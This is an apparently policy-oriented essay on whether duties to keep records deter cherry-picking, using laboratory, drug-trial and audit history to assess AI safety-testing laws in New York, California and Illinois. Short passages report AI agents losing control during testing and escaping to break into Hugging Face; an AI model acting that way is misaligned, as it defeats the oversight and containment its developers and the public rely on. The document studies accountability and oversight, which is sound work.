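Toxicology laboratories, drug companies and accountants have had to keep detailed records for decades, so there is some evidence on what such duties achieve. The evidence is hard to interpret because lawmakers have rarely introduced record-keeping duties on their own. The duties usually came with inspections, public registration or criminal penalties, and often followed a scandal that would have made people more careful anyway.

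### Industrial Bio-Test and the laboratory rules

Companies that want to sell a drug or pesticide must give regulators the results of safety tests, many of them on animals. In the 1970s they often paid private laboratories to run these tests. The largest such laboratory in the United States was Industrial Bio-Test, near Chicago. Rosner and Markowitz report in *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* that it ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35% to 40% of all the tests done in the country's private laboratories.

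Mistakes and inconsistencies in the safety data led the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to send an expert to the laboratory. RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, an account by a professional body for quality-assurance staff, reports that the expert found animals in unhealthy conditions, incomplete data, and records that staff had falsified or made up. Courts later convicted employees of the laboratory and of Monsanto, one of its customers, and the laboratory closed. A wider FDA survey found similar problems at other companies.

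The FDA proposed rules on Good Laboratory Practice in 1976 and issued the final version in 1978 (Peterson, *FDA GLP Regulations*). The rules took effect in June 1979.

The main principle is that an outsider must be able to reconstruct a study from its file. The Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rules define raw data as the original worksheets, records and notes "necessary for the reconstruction and evaluation of the report of that study". An inspector should be able to learn from the file what happened to each rat, without anyone having to repeat the study.

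The Code of Federal Regulations' *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2016) requires staff to record each observation promptly, then date and sign it. If they correct an entry, they must keep the original legible and give the reason. The laboratory keeps the protocol, raw data and final report in an indexed archive, with a named person in charge. A quality assurance unit, separate from the staff who run the study, checks the work as it proceeds.

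That unit also keeps a master schedule, which lists every study at the laboratory with its sponsor, start date and current status. If a sponsor stopped a study because the results were bad, the study would still be on the list and an inspector could ask for the file. This is one of the few old rules that deal directly with completeness. But each schedule covers only one laboratory, so a sponsor that ran the same test at two laboratories could show regulators only the better result.

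The FDA's retention periods are short, and the rule, which FindLaw reproduces, lets the laboratory choose the shortest one that applies. If a company submitted its results in January 2020 and the FDA approved the drug a year later, the laboratory could discard the file in January 2023, two years after approval. Without an approval, it would have to wait until January 2025, five years after submission. If a study is never submitted, the laboratory must keep its records for two years after the study ends.

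Laboratories have a strong reason to comply, because the FDA will not consider a study from a laboratory that refuses to let inspectors in, and it can disqualify a laboratory that seriously breaks the rules. Inspectors can check that the quality assurance unit did its work, but the rule exempts the unit's findings from routine inspection, presumably so that staff will write down problems frankly.

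It's unclear how much fraud the rules prevented, because there doesn't seem to be a public count of falsified studies, or of studies that inspectors could not reconstruct, before and after 1979. Later inspections have found serious falsification. In 2011 the FDA announced that Cetero Research, which measured drug levels in blood samples from human volunteers, had falsified records. In at least 1,900 instances, its records named technicians who were not at its facilities at the time. Good Laboratory Practice doesn't cover studies on humans, so this case is evidence about laboratory records in general. Cetero had kept its paperwork, but it was false, and investigators could show this only by checking where the technicians had really been.

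Other things changed along with the archives. Executives had seen people go to prison, sponsors had learned that a bad laboratory could ruin their applications, and inspectors had begun to visit. Inspection probably mattered more than retention, because Industrial Bio-Test already had records, and the invented ones went undetected until someone came to look. The record rules still made the inspector's work much easier, since months of signed and dated entries are harder to invent than a summary table.

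### What the FDA's files showed about antidepressants

A drug company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug. It has to state in advance how it will measure success and later submit the results, with raw data that the FDA's statisticians reanalyse. The FDA therefore sees failed trials as well as successful ones, while doctors mostly see what appears in journals.

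Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants (12,564 patients in all) with the journal articles on those trials. They searched for an article on each trial and, if they found none, asked the company.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
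|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. The FDA judged only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) to be positive. The drugs also looked more effective in the articles, where their average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations, 32% higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. Each drug still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials.

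In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the writers highlighted another result as if it had been the main one. Nine left out the original main result.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit papers or journals had rejected them. Rejection could explain many of the missing articles. It is a less convincing explanation for the 11 misleading articles, although an editor or reviewer may have asked for a different emphasis.

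The FDA had these files all along, but they did not prevent selective publication. They did protect the FDA's own decisions, because its reviewers could consider the failed trials when judging each drug. They also allowed outsiders to detect the problem years later. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases*, a later analysis of 105 depression trials, identified ten negative trials that were published as positive, and points out that nobody could have established this without the FDA's reviews.

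But outsiders had trouble getting the files. For the eight older drugs, Turner's team relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* reports a similar request for six drugs. The documents lacked the average improvement for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit. The team found the figures for four of these trials on a company's website.

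#### Newer drugs

Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Companies had run 30 trials, 15 of them positive and 15 negative. Journals accurately reported all the positive trials and seven of the negative ones (47%), compared with 11% of the negative trials of older drugs. The published results exaggerated the newer drugs' strength by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

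The FDA had required full results in both periods, so that requirement alone can't explain the improvement. By the time of the newer trials, leading journals had made registration a condition of publication, and a 2007 law required companies to register many trials publicly and post basic results. But companies had also faced lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden antidepressant trials. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues think the policy changes played a major role, but they accept that much of the improvement might have happened without them.

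Their list of trials also gives some support to registration. Eight of the 15 negative trials have a public registry number, and all eight reached a journal. Six of them were reported accurately, and the other two appeared only in a combined article that made them look positive. Six of the seven negative trials without a number were never published. However, five of those six tested a single drug, vilazodone, so the pattern may be due more to that drug's history than to registration.

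### Positive results before and after registration

Publicly registering a clinical trial works much like registering an AI test would. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked for the effect of registration in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

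Seventeen of the 30 trials (57%) published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered before publication.

Kaplan and Irvin also found direct evidence of how registration could have caused the fall. Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome after seeing the results, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have claimed success, which is close to the earlier rate.

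They also considered whether later trials had more often compared a new drug with a good existing one, which would have made success harder, but about the same share used placebos in both periods (60% and 64%). Companies had supported 23 of the 25 later trials, but their influence should have made positive results more common. Missing publications are also an unlikely cause, because large trials nearly always get published and hiding failures would have raised the success rate.

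Two rival explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become more involved, taking a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot show that registration caused the change.

The dates weaken the case for registration further. The main US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but Kaplan and Irvin's list shows that funding for 18 of the 25 later trials had begun before then. Researchers probably registered many of those trials after starting them. Registration could still have stopped these researchers from changing the main outcome at the end, but they had not publicly committed to one at the start.

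*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* compared registered and unregistered trials of new cancer drugs. The registered trials were just as likely to favour the new drug, even after allowing for trial size, blinding and company sponsorship. One possible reason is that companies registered the trials they expected to go well. Because this result differs from Kaplan and Irvin's, the effect of registration is hard to quantify.

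### Outcomes switched despite registration

Registration helps only if somebody compares the plan with the published paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines under which researchers should report every planned outcome and declare any changes.

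The team checked 67 trials against the plans that existed before each trial began. Each check took between one and seven hours. They found undeclared discrepancies in 58 trials (87%). The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. On average, each paper also included 5.4 new outcomes that were not identified as new.

The 87% figure overstates the damage because it includes every departure from the guidelines, whether or not it made the treatment look better. A missing minor outcome may be harmless, but 13 of the 67 papers (19%) left out at least one main outcome, which is more worrying.

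The team then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The *New England Journal*'s editors answered that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". Only one of the 58 letters led to a formal correction of how a paper had reported its outcomes.

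Some of the editors' objections had merit. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* complained that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and the team found a trial with three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol. But the pre-trial protocols that the journal preferred were not publicly available for any of its five trials in the sample, so readers had no better documents to check than the registry entries.

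Goldacre and colleagues had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so their figures don't show that registration failed. Misreporting might have been worse without it. The figures do show that researchers will depart from a public plan when those in charge of publication don't enforce it. This may help explain why registration looks so much more effective in the trials Kaplan and Irvin studied, whose single funder took a close interest in how researchers ran and reported them.

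### Offers to share data

Many journals ask authors to state whether others can have their data. *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) examined whether authors honour these statements. The study covered every article that 333 open-access BioMed Central journals published in January 2019. In 1,792 of these articles, the authors had offered to share their data, and the researchers asked them for it.

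The Meta-Research Center's *Promised Data Unavailable?* quotes results showing that only 254 authors (14%) replied and 123 (6.8%) supplied the data.

The study measured access to data, so it can't show how many authors had lost theirs. Some had probably changed jobs or taken the email for spam. Others may have had the files but not wanted to spend time tidying them, or may have needed permission from patients. All of them had made a public promise and faced almost no consequences for breaking it. By contrast, US federal regulations (eCFR) impose a legal duty on laboratories to keep the raw data from some chemical tests for at least five years after submitting the results, whether or not anyone has asked for it.

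### Auditing after Enron

In October 2001 the energy company Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began asking questions the next day. Staff at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, then shredded many documents about Enron. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it collapsed.

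The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that staff knew they were doing wrong. The Court did not settle when a company may destroy its records (New England Biz Law Update, 2005).

Congress had already passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Arnold & Porter's *Sarbanes-Oxley Document Retention Requirements For Auditors* (2003), a law firm's briefing, links the shredding to four provisions in the Act on keeping documents. Section 802, reproduced in CCH's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002), makes it a crime to destroy or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and sets their standards.

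#### The experienced auditor

The PCAOB's standard on audit records, *AS 1215*, requires the file to contain enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the audit team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. An experienced auditor is someone who understands auditing and has studied the client's industry.

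Under this test, as under the laboratory rules, the record must let a reader reconstruct the work but need not let them repeat it. The test predates Enron. The PCAOB's published reasons trace it to the rules for auditing government bodies, where outside reviewers had long read the files of audits they took no part in. The Board adopted it because its own inspectors would do the same with company audits. Unlike the replication clause, the test was therefore written for a particular reader who was certain to exist.

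Audit teams must finish the audit file within 14 days of releasing their report. The Board shortened this limit from 45 days in amendments published in the Federal Register (2024). After the deadline, staff may add documents if they record a name, the date and the reason, but they may not remove any. The firm must keep the file for seven years.

The standard also requires auditors to keep significant information that contradicts their conclusion. Andersen's policy, as the Supreme Court described it, called for a central file containing only what was relevant to supporting the firm's work. An auditor who followed such a policy today would break the rules if the file left out a colleague's serious disagreement with the conclusion.

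As an exception, audit staff may leave out information that at first seemed contradictory but turned out to be wrong or incomplete, as long as they resolved the conflict properly. They may also discard superseded drafts and notes of early thinking. A dishonest auditor could abuse this exception, because the team itself decides whether it has resolved a conflict, and a later reader can't check that decision if the team has removed the evidence.

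The Board also proposed that inspectors presume a firm had not done any work missing from its file, unless the firm proved otherwise. Auditors objected that courts might adopt the presumption in lawsuits, and the Board dropped the wording. A firm with a gap in its file must still produce other persuasive evidence that it did the work, and an oral explanation alone is not enough.

The Board's standard requires auditors to create a record, and a separate SEC rule requires them to keep it, including relevant emails, so that investigators can use it. The SEC's *Final Rule* sets the same seven-year period. The SEC originally proposed requiring auditors to keep records that cast doubt on the final conclusion as well as those that supported it.

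#### Altered work papers in Brazil

Some auditors have falsified their files despite these rules. In December 2016 the Board fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million, the largest penalty the Board had imposed up to then. The firm had knowingly issued false audit reports. Staff then altered work papers to hide the problems from inspectors and gave false testimony to investigators. The Board also punished 12 former partners and employees.

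The duty to keep an unaltered file did not prevent the cover-up, but it made the cover-up a separate offence, which is easier to prove than a bad judgement about a client's accounts. The Board could punish the alterations only because it had the power to inspect the firm, question its staff and demand documents. An auditor who expected nobody to read the file would have had little reason to alter it or to write it carefully.

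#### Did audits improve?

In 2023, almost 20 years after the standard took effect, the Board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in about 46% of the audits reviewed. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. These rates can't be used to judge whether audits are better than in 2001, because no comparable inspections existed then. Inspectors also concentrate on audits they consider risky, so the average audit is probably better than those they inspect.

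Comparing audits before and after Sarbanes-Oxley would also make it hard to isolate the effect of the record-keeping rules, because the act changed other things at the same time. It stopped auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and introduced inspections of audit firms. One of the five largest accounting firms had also just collapsed, which may have changed how other auditors worked.

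The most useful evidence comes from *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016), which studied foreign auditors of companies listed on American exchanges. All had to follow the PCAOB's standards, including the one on record-keeping, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

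Both groups had the same duty to keep records, so that duty can't explain the difference between them. The most likely cause is the prospect of inspection, though countries that turn inspectors away may also differ in how strictly their own regulators treat auditors. Inspectors work mainly from the records and could have done little without them, so the comparison doesn't show that the records were useless.

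## Whether keeping records deters cherry-picking

A duty to keep AI test records, like the one for auditors, would probably need other conditions to hold before it changed anyone's behaviour. The argument that it would deter cherry-picking has five premises:

1. The file would contain the unfavourable results.
2. Someone able to understand the file might read it.
3. That reader would compare it with what the developer published.
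4. A mismatch would bring the developer a cost.
5. The developer expects that cost to exceed the gain from cherry-picking.

### Objections and replies

A record-keeping duty may fail against a developer that plans to deceive, because one willing to hide a score of eight from the public may also be willing to keep it out of the file. The duty would then catch only the companies that need it least. But a lot of selective reporting is probably unplanned. Staff who see scores of five and eight may sincerely decide that few attackers could build the stronger scaffold, and report only the five. If they think they have done nothing wrong, they have no reason to destroy the record of the eight. Employees would also be more reluctant to deliberately leave a run out of the file than out of a system card, because they would know they were falsifying a record.

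The developer may also expect that nobody will ever open the file, since the replication clause gave no outsider the right to open it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) similarly argues that California's SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

Even officials who demand records may not get them. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 15 November 2026. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the office alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The office says, however,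 that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, so the pressure produced some disclosure.

Deterrence only requires that someone might read the file, and keeping the file longer makes that more likely. If there is a 2% chance each year that someone opens it for a lawsuit, audit or investigation, the chance over eight years is about 15%. If the developer deletes the file after 90 days, the chance is about 0.5%.

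Someone who reads the file may not be checking for cherry-picking. An investigator who wants to know how an agent escaped from a test, for example, has little reason to check the scores in the system card. Medical journals held researchers' plans and papers and still missed many switched outcomes. But comparing the file with the published scores is easy once somebody thinks of it, particularly if the file begins with a list of runs. The Midas Project made a similar comparison when it checked OpenAI's promise of risk tiers against its later system cards, which it could do only because OpenAI had published both.

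A developer may also face no penalty for a mismatch, because it can usually explain it. SB 53 has the same good-faith exemption as New York's amended law, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The developer could say it honestly thought the stronger scaffold was unrealistic. Good records make this defence easier to test, because dated notes show whether staff rejected the scaffold before or after they saw its score. An attorney general can also use older laws. California brought its case against OpenAI under its general statutes on unfair competition and nuisance.

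Finally, the gain from cherry-picking may be larger than any fine. Eden, in *New York’s RAISE Act*, notes that the largest developers have revenues in the tens of billions of dollars, and calls a $1 million penalty "a rounding error, not a deterrent". He is right about the fine, so the case for deterrence has to rely on consequences other than fines.

### The weakest premise under each law

The premise most likely to fail depends on what the legislature left out.

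| Law | Weakest premise | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed | A mismatch would bring a cost | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat |
| RAISE Act as signed | Someone able to understand the file might read it | No outsider had a right to the test records |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | The file would contain the unfavourable results | No duty to keep test records |
| Illinois, with audits from 2028 | The file would contain the unfavourable results | An auditor will come, but the developer need not have kept the tests |
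| EU AI Act and Code | The reader would compare the file with what the developer published | The AI Office has few experts, and its main job is to check compliance with the Act |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | The file would contain the unfavourable results | The duty covers materials that support the assessment, not every run |

New York's act, as signed, had the best combination of a detailed file and a large fine, but it gave no one the job of reading the file. Illinois requires an audit but no such file. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as the only one in an American AI law, although Virginia has told its officials to study a system of independent verification organisations. A state that combined New York's original clause with the Illinois audit would have a much better chance of deterring cherry-picking than either state has alone.

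### A simple model of the expected penalty

The chance of a penalty depends on three other chances: *r*, that a capable person reads the file; *m*, that this reader notices the mismatch; and *s*, that a penalty follows. If *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from cherry-picking, a developer that cares only about money will be deterred when

*r* × *m* × *s* × *F* > *G*.

If there is a 50% chance that someone reads the file, a 40% chance that the reader notices the mismatch, and a 50% chance that a penalty follows, the overall chance of a penalty is 10%. The table shows the largest gain that each maximum fine would deter at three levels of risk.

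| Maximum fine | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (New York now, first violation) | $10,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| $3 million (New York now, later violation) | $30,000 | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| $10 million (RAISE Act as signed, first violation) | $100,000 | $1 million | $5 million |
| $30 million (RAISE Act as signed, later violation) | $300,000 | $3 million | $15 million |

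New York cut the RAISE Act's penalties to a tenth, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. That also cut the deterrent to a tenth. A California State Assembly analysis shows that California's legislators had already made similar changes to SB 53, reducing its maximum penalty from $10 million and adding the good-faith exception.

Even a short delay can cost a developer more than these amounts. Suppose a company's annual revenue is $500 million, the level at which the heaviest state duties begin, and a new model will increase it by 10%. Each day of delay then costs the company about $137,000. If adding the stronger safeguards would take one day, avoiding them by cherry-picking would save the company more than $100,000, the largest gain that New York's present fine would outweigh at a 10% risk. Under the original fine, cherry-picking would have to save more than a week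 to be worthwhile.

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the same assumptions give a loss of about $5.5 million per day of delay. A certain fine of $1 million would cost it less than a five-hour delay. The European maximum of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for this company, and a 10% chance of paying it would cost more, on average, than a 10-day delay. But that fine is for breaching the AI Act, and a misleading system card may not be a breach.

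If a developer repeated the misleading score in five documents, a court could count five violations, which would bring the maximum penalty in New York to $13 million. But the law requires courts to set penalties by severity, and few first offenders would get the maximum.

The model also helps separate the effect of the record-keeping duty from that of the fine. Developers already keep many test records for their own purposes. If the chance of a penalty is 6% without the duty and 10% with it, a $1 million fine already deters cherry-picking that would gain a developer up to $60,000, and the duty raises that limit to $100,000. The duty would matter more for developers that would otherwise delete their records.

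All these probabilities are invented, since nobody has enough cases to estimate them. Staff also don't calculate this way. Some would never publish a misleading score, whatever the fine, and others may not realise they are taking a risk.

### Costs beyond the fine

Employees who know about the hidden run can make detection much more likely, because any of them might report it. If ten people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 9.6%. A stored record makes a report far more useful, because an investigator can ask for a particular file rather than rely on the employee's memory. The record also protects developers from false accusations.

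Whistleblower protection differs between states. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that workers covered by California's law can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that New York's final law has no whistleblower protections. Engineers in New York may still get some help from other employment laws, but they have less reason to feel safe than engineers covered by California's law.

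Federal securities law also prohibits developers that sell shares to the public from making statements that mislead investors, and shareholders can sue for their losses. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), investors sued a company whose subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil. The company had not discussed a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, and its share price later fell by 41%. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), the main anti-fraud rule, but can sue over a half-truth, which is a true statement that misleads because it leaves out something important.

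Publishing the score of five without the score of eight looks like a half-truth. A 2% chance of a $50 million settlement with investors would deter cherry-picking that gained the company up to $1 million, as much as a 10% chance of New York's original fine would. But investors would have to prove that the score mattered to them, that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless about it, and that the deception caused their loss. That might be hard for one hacking test among dozens. The rules are stricter for the registration statement a company files before it first sells shares to the public, because the law there also covers omitting required facts.

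Losses from a damaged reputation are harder to estimate. A government department or a bank might stop buying from a developer that had hidden a dangerous result, and outside testers might refuse to be publicly associated with it. Losing one $20 million contract would cost more than the largest fine for a first violation under any of the state laws that set fixed maximums. But customers may not care about a test that is irrelevant to the product they use, and there is no good evidence on how they react to selective safety reporting.

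These costs probably outweigh current state fines for most large developers. But they depend heavily on publicity, so they do little to deter a company that is confident no outsider will see the file.

### How records support the ban on misleading statements

To show that a published score misled readers, an attorney general needs evidence of what the developer found and, in some cases, what its staff knew. The test record can supply both, so the replication clause in New York's signed act complemented the ban on knowing omissions. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) contains the act's text.

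The current laws in New York and California ban misleading statements without mentioning omissions. How much the records help therefore depends on what the developer wrote. Suppose the developer with scores of five and eight chose one of these sentences:

- "In all our testing, the model solved no more than 12.5% of the tasks." This is false, and the record of the other run proves it.
- "The model solved 12.5% of the tasks." This is true of one run but probably misleading, because readers will assume that it represents the testing fairly.
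- "We judged the model's hacking ability to be below our threshold." The attorney general would have to show that staff did not believe this or had no reasonable basis for it. Notes from the decision would matter more than the scores.

If the developer left the test out altogether, there would be no statement about it to call misleading. Courts interpreting the state laws might borrow the Supreme Court's distinction between half-truths and silence. The attorney general could still argue that the developer committed a separate violation by failing to publish a proper summary of its assessments. But the law gives little guidance on how much a summary may leave out.

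A developer can also mislead without hiding a bad score. Suppose it ran the 40 tasks once, with a low token limit, and accurately reported five successes without mentioning the limit. An expert who read the records would see that the test was weak. The published sentence might still be lawful, because it is true and staff could defend their choice of limit. The records would therefore reveal some poor reporting that the ban would not punish, but an official could use them to ask for a better test next time.

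### Unwanted effects

Developers might respond by running fewer tests, because each optional test creates a file that an opponent could use in court. The ban on misleading statements adds to this incentive, because a developer that never tries the stronger scaffold can honestly report the lower score. This is conjecture, as there doesn't seem to be any evidence that a record-keeping duty has reduced safety testing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the US government's concern that too much regulation discourages AI development, but that is a broader claim about building models.

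The effect would probably be small for established tests, because outsiders would notice if one disappeared from the next system card. Exploratory tests are at greater risk because nobody outside the company expects them, yet they sometimes reveal dangers that the standard tests miss. This is another reason to ask only for an automatic log of exploratory runs.

Staff might also stop writing down their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, but admits to not knowing what works in court. The same reasoning could apply to internal memos, and staff might discuss an alarming result by telephone and file only the scores. This is also conjecture, though quite plausible in any company whose lawyers expect a lawsuit. The best remedy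 is to require the file to include the reasons for the decision, so that omitting them is itself a breach.

There is slightly more evidence that developers could move work outside the legal definition. OpenAI committed to its risk tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published to meet California's law. Nolan and Forlini report that OpenAI assessed its later models under a different document, the Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, that document has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with the law.

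There is no proof that OpenAI did this to avoid a duty, but the case shows that a company can test its models under one document while the law binds it to another. Under New York's signed act, a developer could have moved its most revealing tests into a separate research programme and argued that neither the act nor its own protocol required them. A definition based on what a test measures would be harder to avoid than one based on which document mentions it.

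The most likely unwanted effect is that developers would treat the file as a formality. Staff might save every transcript under an unhelpful name and copy the same description of the scaffold into 50 files without checking whether anyone could follow it. In other fields, most researchers who promised to share their data did not supply it when asked, which supports this worry. But this is only an analogy, because nobody has yet had to comply with a replication clause long enough to show how developers would behave.

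The obvious way to make record-keeping deter cherry-picking is to inspect the records. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as part of a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to demonstrate that their processes work. An auditor could quickly tell whether the records are useful by asking staff to find and explain three old tests.

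### Benefits other than deterrence

Test records would be useful even if every developer were honest. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, describe METR's finding that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's own report, unlike METR's, quoted almost none of the models' reasoning. Two readers of the same incident records may make very different choices about what to show the public, which is a good reason to give more than one reader access.

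Records also let developers compare models over time. Suppose that this year's model solves five of the 40 tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and next year's solves nine with a limit of 50 million. Nobody can tell from the scores alone how much of the increase came from the model and how much from the higher limit. If the developer has kept a record of the old procedure, it can run the new model under both limits. Old transcripts may also become more informative, because a better AI grader could find successes or warning signs that the original one missed.

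Stored transcripts also make honest mistakes easier to correct. If staff discover that a flag checker has been rejecting answers with a stray space, they can regrade all the transcripts in minutes. Without the transcripts, they would have to run the test again, if the model still existed, and they couldn't tell from the new score exactly what the old one should have been.

The same records can protect a developer that has done nothing wrong. If a rival or a former employee accuses it of hiding a bad result, it can show an auditor every run and its reasons for choosing the one it published, rather than just asking people to believe it. This gives companies some reason to keep good records voluntarily, but less reason to keep the ones that might embarrass them, which are the ones deterrence depends on.

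### Supporters and critics

Mowshowitz, one of the best-known supporters of SB 1047, hoped that the bill would put pressure on companies because "everyone can see and evaluate what they are doing". Critics could point out poor work, warn the company and, if necessary, apply public pressure. Published safety plans might plausibly have this effect, but the test records would not, because the replication clause did not let the public see them.

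Mowshowitz (2025), in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, argues that New York's bill was written with great care to avoid imposing substantial costs on developers. He strongly supported it but considered it insufficient on its own. The low cost is a good argument for keeping the records, but it is not evidence that keeping them would change anyone's behaviour.

Brianna January of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the New York bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". Mowshowitz replied that none of them would have to do anything, because the duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Eden raises a similar worry about a startup that spends $5 million on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. Under the signed text, such a model could count as a frontier model,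 but the duties fell on "large developers", and the startup would not have spent enough to be one.

Eden's main criticism is better. He doubts that a controlled test can reproduce harms that appear only when millions of people use a model, so developers may end up with "compliance theater", carefully documenting tests that predict very little. Complete records could not answer this objection, because it concerns the value of the tests. He probably takes it too far, since some dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, do show up in controlled tests.

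ARI has the opposite criticism of the current approach and wants independent verification. It quotes a report commissioned by California's governor that cites the tobacco industry as proof that companies can distort public understanding despite the available evidence. Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, another advocacy group, believes that Illinois's law provides independent verification. In a statement in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, he says that the law replaces "blind trust with verifiable disclosure". That overstates what the law does for test scores, because the auditor can verify a score only if the developer has chosen to keep the evidence.
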